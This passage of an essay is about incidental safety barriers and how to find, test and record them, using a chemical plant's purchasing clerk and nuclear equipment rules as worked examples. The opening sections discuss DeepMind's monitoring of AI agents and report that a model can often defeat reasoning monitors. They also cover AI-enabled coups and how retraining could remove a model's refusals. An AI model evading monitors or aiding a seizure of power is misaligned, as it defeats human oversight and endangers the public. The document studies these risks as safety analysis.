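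The main defence is for trusted AI systems to monitor the agents. DeepMind measures what fraction of the agents' activity these monitors cover, what fraction of bad behaviour they catch, and how long a response takes. There were no such figures for "default oversight". If the response is in time, the two fractions give a pass-through probability. For example, monitors that cover 90 per cent of activity and catch 80 per cent of the bad behaviour in it stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of bad behaviour, so 28 per cent gets through.

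DeepMind had already used a prototype to analyse a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events it flagged came from agents that misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish, not from hostile intent. Ordinary colleagues might have caught many such mistakes in passing, so the monitors may be replacing incidental barriers as well as guarding against scheming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also has a section on this kind of control. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, when it has a reason to, the model can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

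None of these documents withdraws the 2025 claim about human employees or lists what default oversight contained. But DeepMind now depends less on default oversight, because it has replaced some of those unexamined checks with barriers that have a stated purpose and can be tested.

### Needing people's work and cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that governments, companies and other institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people to work for them. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system disobeys anyone.

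Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader who wants to seize or hold power illegally has until now needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting them, and the attempt collapsed within days. A leader whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems would not face such refusals.

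Both arguments describe incidental barriers, because work does not exist to give people influence over governments and armies do not recruit soldiers to block coups. The designed barriers against the same harms are elections, courts and constitutions. Automation abolishes none of these, so an analyst who listed only them would conclude that it leaves people's protection unchanged.

One reply is that the designed barriers may be enough. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections are easier to defend in a society that needs its voters' labour. The example of pensioners can't settle the question, because they live in societies that still need workers. Countries that live mainly on oil are a closer comparison. Norway stayed democratic, though it had strong institutions before it found oil,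 while many other oil states have never been democracies.

The need for labour was also never a dependable protection. Slave owners needed slaves' work and treated them with great cruelty.

People gain influence from their work only if they can withhold it, which usually requires some legal freedom. This supports a narrower version of the claim, in which automation matters most where workers are already free to strike, resign or refuse.

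Cooperation in a coup is similar. Suppose a leader needs 100 officials and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If they all watch each other and do the same thing, the chance is 95 per cent. People often follow each other once a coup seems to be succeeding, and many coup leaders have found enough willing helpers.

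Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. This designed barrier could be stricter than an average official's conscience. But copies of one model are likely to refuse or obey together, so a thousand copies are closer to one independent check than to a thousand. Whoever can retrain the model may be able to remove all the refusals at once, which is why Davidson and colleagues also want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties.

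## How to find, test and record incidental barriers

Suppose the chemical plant plans to replace the clerk's budget approval with software in a year. Before then, somebody has to discover that the clerk stops some dangerous orders, estimate how many, and record the answer where the people managing the change will see it.

### Watching, asking and near misses

The simplest method is to sit beside the clerk for a few days. Under the written procedure, the clerk compares each total with the remaining budget, but an observer would see the clerk also look at the price, remember last week's delivery and sometimes pick up the phone. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes research that found similar habits among control-room operators. Operators stuck reminder notes around their controls, even after computers had replaced the old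 panels. They also used the approval of work requests to protect their attention, timing it so that the work would not interfere with monitoring.

The observer probably won't see the clerk stop a dangerous order. If the clerk stops two a year, the chance of seeing one in any given week is about 4 per cent. Calls about harmless mistakes are likely to be more frequent, and the observer can ask what prompted each one. The observer can also ask about the worst mistake the clerk remembers. The clerk may be more careful than usual when watched.

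Near misses can also reveal incidental barriers. Investigators usually ask what went wrong, but they can also ask what stopped the accident, whether anyone intended it to do so, and what would have happened without it. Asking these questions about the blocked payments at the New York Fed would have led investigators to the sanctions review, and asking them about the blown fuses at the hospitals with a Therac-20 would have led to the software error.

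At the chemical plant, asking the same questions whenever a tanker is turned away would identify the gate technician as a barrier, but not the clerk, because nobody reports a corrected order as a near miss. The finance system may still list orders that somebody cancelled or changed before approval. An engineer who knows the tanks could check a year's list in an afternoon for orders that would have brought the wrong liquid.

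Investigators may also take people for granted and so overlook them. Brabazon and Conlin found that staffing levels were rarely listed as a cause in accident reports, though overloaded operators were often mentioned. They suggest that investigators may have treated the number of staff as a given and looked for causes elsewhere. The same habit could lead an investigator to overlook a person who prevents accidents.

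### Drawing the whole system

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four steps, which would go as follows at the plant:

1. Define the purpose. The loss to prevent is a death from chlorine, and the hazard is acid in the bleach tank.
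2. Draw the control structure. Departments place orders, the clerk approves them, the supplier delivers, and the technician accepts tankers or turns them away.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as approving an order for acid that is meant for the bleach tank.
4. Work out how each one could happen. For example, the form shows a product code but not what the tank contains.

For the third step, the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* list four kinds of hazardous action. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give a safe one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. The clerk could therefore cause harm by approving acid or by taking three days to approve a new sensor for the interlock.

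An analyst who diagrams the purchasing process will include the clerk, unless the diagram starts at the gate. A LOPA team working from plant drawings might never include the clerk. But the purchasing analysis concentrates on how the clerk could wrongly approve an order. To learn about the phone calls, the analyst must also ask why the clerk sometimes refuses.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example of how something outside the obvious boundary can affect a system. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device therefore disabled cars travelling on ferries, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived, even though no part had failed. An incidental barrier is the helpful counterpart of such an effect, and an analyst can miss it for the same reason.

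Leveson and Thomas also report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. Leveson created STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. The comparisons also concern finding ways a system can cause harm, which is a different task from finding unrecorded protection.

Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) starts from normal work. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then asks how it varies from day to day and how that variation affects other activities. For the accounts clerk who approves orders, the input is an order form, the resources include a memory of last week's deliveries, and the budget rules are the control. The output is usually an approved order but occasionally a phone call to the ordering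 department. The analyst adds a line to the diagram for these calls, which no procedure mentions and which would stop if software replaced the clerk.

FRAM therefore seems better suited than STPA to finding the clerk. But it still depends on somebody mentioning the calls and gives no pass-through probability, and a diagram of a whole plant can become too tangled to read.

Leveson is sceptical of Hollnagel's wider programme, which studies what goes right as well as what goes wrong. She thinks that it focuses almost entirely on human operators and that engineers should instead build resilience into the whole system, though she allows that a few of its ideas might be useful in limited ways. Finding the clerk seems to be one such use, because someone has to examine orders that turned out well. Her objection matters more when the plant then has to decide whether to keep depending on the clerk's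 habits.

Brabazon and Conlin developed a staffing assessment for the British regulator, HSE, which was worried that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. Assessors work through eight trees of yes-or-no questions about detecting an incident, diagnosing it and recovering from it. If the control-room operator sometimes leaves the room, for instance, they ask whether the process could become unrecoverable before the operator returns. They also grade the organisation on twelve ladders, each of which covers a topic such as training or fatigue and has a line between acceptable and unacceptable.

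This assessment would probably miss the clerk, who has no part in responding to incidents. It could count the clerk's calls against the plant if they went to the control room, because one of its principles is to minimise distractions such as phone calls and administrative work. Its procedure for changes would still work for a sign-off as well as a shift team. The site assesses its existing arrangements, revises the proposed change until its rating is at least as good as theirs, and repeats the assessment within six months of making the change.

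For a single approval, spending a morning with the clerk and an afternoon reviewing the cancelled orders would probably reveal more per hour than any formal method. Diagrams are more useful when a change removes many steps at once, such as when an AI agent takes over a whole job.

### Measuring what the clerk stops

Once the plant knows about the phone calls, the clerk can log every order queried, what looked odd about it and how the query was resolved. The log should also include orders that departments cancelled themselves while waiting for approval, since those would have gone to the supplier if approval had been instant.

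The log records only catches, so misses have to be counted at the gate and the interlock. If the clerk stops two wrong orders in a year and eight wrong tankers arrive, the clerk's catch rate is two in ten. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 3 to 56 per cent.

Planting errors gives a better estimate. Somebody adds orders with wrong codes to the clerk's queue and makes sure none can reach the supplier. Anthropic used this method in its study of coding agents, showing testers dangerous commands that never ran. If the clerk stops 10 of 50 planted orders, the catch rate is again 20 per cent, but the plausible range narrows to 10–34 per cent.

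The planted orders have to resemble real mistakes. If they all carry an odd price and only half of the real ones do, the test will overstate how many real mistakes the clerk catches. Copies of old mistakes are a good starting point. Fifty planted errors in a year would make wrong orders six times as common as usual, and a clerk who keeps finding errors may look harder for them. Managers should tell staff that such tests take place and should not punish anyone for the results, or the clerk may start querying everything. The test measures only what the clerk notices on the form, so it leaves out the benefit of a supplier who rings while an order is waiting.

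The plant can also run the new software alongside the clerk for a few months, with only the clerk's decisions taking effect, and investigate each order on which they disagree. Wrong orders that only the clerk stopped show what the plant stands to lose, and those that only the software would have stopped show what it would gain. This comparison misses wrong orders that both approve, which will be noticed only at the gate, if at all.

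A short parallel run can give false reassurance. In three months, a plant with 2,000 orders a year handles about 500, of which two or three are wrong. A clerk who stops one wrong order in five has a 61 per cent chance of stopping none of them, so the plant would probably see no loss. Testing the clerk and the software on the same planted errors avoids this problem. Neither test shows what will happen once instant approval encourages departments to order more often.

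### The rule of three

If a check catches nothing in *n* independent test cases, its true catch rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A check with catch rate *c* has a (1 − *c*)ⁿ chance of catching nothing in *n* cases. This chance is 5 per cent when *c* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For *n* = 300, the limit is 1 per cent. Its meaning depends on what the 300 cases were. If they were wrong orders inserted as a test and the clerk stopped none, the probability that the clerk passes such an error is above 0.99, and the plant would lose very little by removing the approval.

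If they were 300 ordinary orders, nearly all of them correct, the result means only that the clerk catches fewer than one wrong order per 100 orders handled. At 2,000 orders a year, that could still be up to 20 wrong orders caught. Even the attentive clerk, who stops nine wrong orders a year, has about a 26 per cent chance of catching none in 300 orders.

Testing a barrier against a rare hazard is harder still. Suppose a supplier renumbers its products once in ten years, and an order for bleach then brings acid until somebody notices. The plant handles 300 orders in about eight weeks, so the chance that the renumbering falls within the test is about 1.5 per cent. If it doesn't, the test contains no cases of this hazard, so the relevant *n* is 0 instead of 300 and the rule gives no limit on how often the clerk would catch it. The plant would have to wait 30 years for a 95 per cent chance of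 seeing even one case.

The cases must also be independent, unlike the false orders at the New York Fed. At the plant, 300 orders that one clerk approves during the year-end rush are weak evidence of what would happen in a quiet week in spring.

Simulation can partly fill the gap, as it did when researchers tested pilots with hazards scripted into the radio traffic. The plant could show the clerk an order with the supplier's new codes and see what the clerk does. But simulation can test only the hazards that somebody has thought of.

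### How reactor operators record unclassified equipment

American nuclear rules traditionally divided reactor equipment into two groups. Safety-related equipment is what a plant needs to withstand a defined set of accidents, and it carries special requirements for testing, quality control and paperwork. Risk models later gave engineers a way to identify safety-related equipment that matters little and other equipment that matters a great deal. NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) therefore introduced a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69, which sorts equipment by two questions. Is it classed as safety-related, and does it matter for safety? The answers give four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC categories:

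| | Matters for safety | Matters little for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as safety-related | RISC-1: the special requirements remain | RISC-3: lighter requirements replace many of the special ones |
| Not classed as safety-related | RISC-2: the operator must maintain the performance that the analysis assumes | RISC-4: ordinary industrial practice is enough |

Equipment matters for safety if losing it could significantly weaken defence in depth, reduce safety margins or increase risk. RISC-2 is the closest category to an incidental barrier, but the two aren't identical, because an operator may have installed some RISC-2 equipment partly for safety even though it was never in the official class. The rule also covers only equipment, so it has no category for a person's approval.

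The current eCFR text, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, requires a panel with expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, operation, design and plant systems to make the classification. The panel must classify whole systems, so an operator can't pick only the parts it wants to stop testing. The operator must record its reasons before dropping any requirement, monitor RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment, and review the results at least once every two refuelling outages.

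Some companies objected that RISC-2 would bring expensive new duties. NRC answered that it did not intend to apply the full quality rules to this equipment, but that operators needed a sound technical basis for any performance they credited in their risk models. A decision that one pump matters little may depend on another pump working as well as assumed in the model. Similarly, a chemical plant that relaxes its gate check because few wrong tankers arrive is relying on the clerk to keep that number low.

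Operators seem to have adopted the rule mainly to save money. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2006), a guide from the American power industry's research institute, reports results from the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant that pioneered the approach. Engineers there found that 76 per cent of the safety-related items mattered little for safety, while 1 per cent of the other items did matter. In individual systems at South Texas and two other plants, between zero and 20 per cent of the items not classified as safety-related mattered.

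NRC approved the first use of the rule itself in 2014, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Wysor and Lee (2019), in *Applying 10 CFR50.69 to Nuclear Procurement*, give examples from Vogtle, including a pump that cost about $200,000 under the special requirements and about $40,000 without them. They also warn of hidden costs, such as the engineers' time. According to NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, operators had applied to use the rule at 73 reactor units by September 2025, and NRC had approved 67 of the applications.

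The savings come from RISC-3, and the published figures don't show whether RISC-2 equipment became more reliable. But operators had a financial reason to review whole systems, and they also found important equipment that the old classes had left out. A company that looks for sign-offs it can safely remove might find its incidental barriers in the same way.

Complete risk models may soon become more important. NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let operators use risk calculations to show that a plant change causes no more than a minimal increase in certain risks. Omitting a barrier would distort those calculations.

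### A register entry for a sign-off

The plant could record the clerk's approval like this, assuming the test results above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Official purpose | To keep each department's orders within its budget |
| Hazard | Acid in the bleach tank |
| What it has stopped | Two wrong orders in the past 12 months |
| How it works | The clerk notices an odd price or a repeated delivery and rings the department |
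| Evidence | A year's log, and 10 catches from 50 planted errors |
| Known weaknesses | The end of the financial year, and temporary staff |
| Owner | The finance director for the approval, and the safety manager for this entry |
| What would replace it | A software check of each order against a separate record of what the tanks contain |
| Credit in the risk analysis | None |
| Last reviewed | March, before the choice of new software |

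The line about credit keeps the entry from becoming an excuse to buy a worse interlock.

If the entry is kept only in the safety office, the finance department may automate the approval without seeing it. The approval procedure should therefore carry a note telling staff to speak to the safety manager before they change the form, staffing or software. The note also helps with changes that nobody would otherwise think to send for a risk review.

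### Adopting, replacing or dropping the check

When the software is ready, the plant can either adopt the clerk's check as a designed barrier, replace it with another form of protection, or drop it and record the loss of protection.

To adopt the check, the plant would have the clerk keep reading chemical orders while the software handles everything else. It would put somebody in charge of the check, train the clerk's stand-ins, print the contents of each tank on the form and repeat the planted-error test every year. It would not have to credit the check in its risk calculation.

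A replacement can go anywhere in the sequence. With the clerk who stops one wrong order in five, the accident frequency is 0.008 per year, and without the clerk it rises to 0.01. If a second sample at the gate halves the technician's misses, the frequency falls to 0.005, which is lower than it was with the clerk. The second sample would not make up for losing the clerk who stops nine in ten, because the frequency would rise from 0.001 to 0.005. Replacing either clerk this way also makes the plant depend more on the gate, so a day of poor testing there would matter more.

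If the plant drops the check, the analyst should raise the expected number of wrong tankers from eight a year to ten, and a supervisor should compare that figure with the number that actually arrive. Someone responsible for the chlorine risk should accept the increase in writing. The finance director benefits from the savings and is poorly placed to judge how much dropping the check reduces safety.

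Making an incidental check a formal requirement may make it less effective. In the Australian hospital, double-checks were required but were rarely independent. A clerk who has to tick a box marked "chemical verified" may tick it without thinking. It is probably better to preserve what makes the check work, such as the price on the form and the authority to hold an order, than to add another signature. The plant can also compare how many planted errors the clerk catches before and after the change, and undo the change if the clerk catches fewer. Sagan's warning about shirking is a reason to include the gate technician in the same tests.

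A register can also grow until nobody reads it. The plant could list only checks whose loss would make a serious accident at least a tenth more frequent, and remove entries that nobody has supported with evidence for several years. The 1 per cent figure from South Texas suggests that such a list can be short, although approvals may not follow the same pattern as pumps. The plant could also limit the work by investigating a check only when somebody proposes to change it, but it would then miss checks that disappear without a proposal, for example when an experienced clerk retires.

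Keeping every check would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. If the clerk spends three minutes on each of 2,000 orders a year, the approval takes 100 hours. If the clerk stops one wrong order in five, those hours prevent about one accident in 500 years, and the same time spent on sampling at the gate might prevent more. People may exaggerate what a check catches because they dislike the new software, or a manager may assume that the clerk catches nothing. A planted-error test can expose both.
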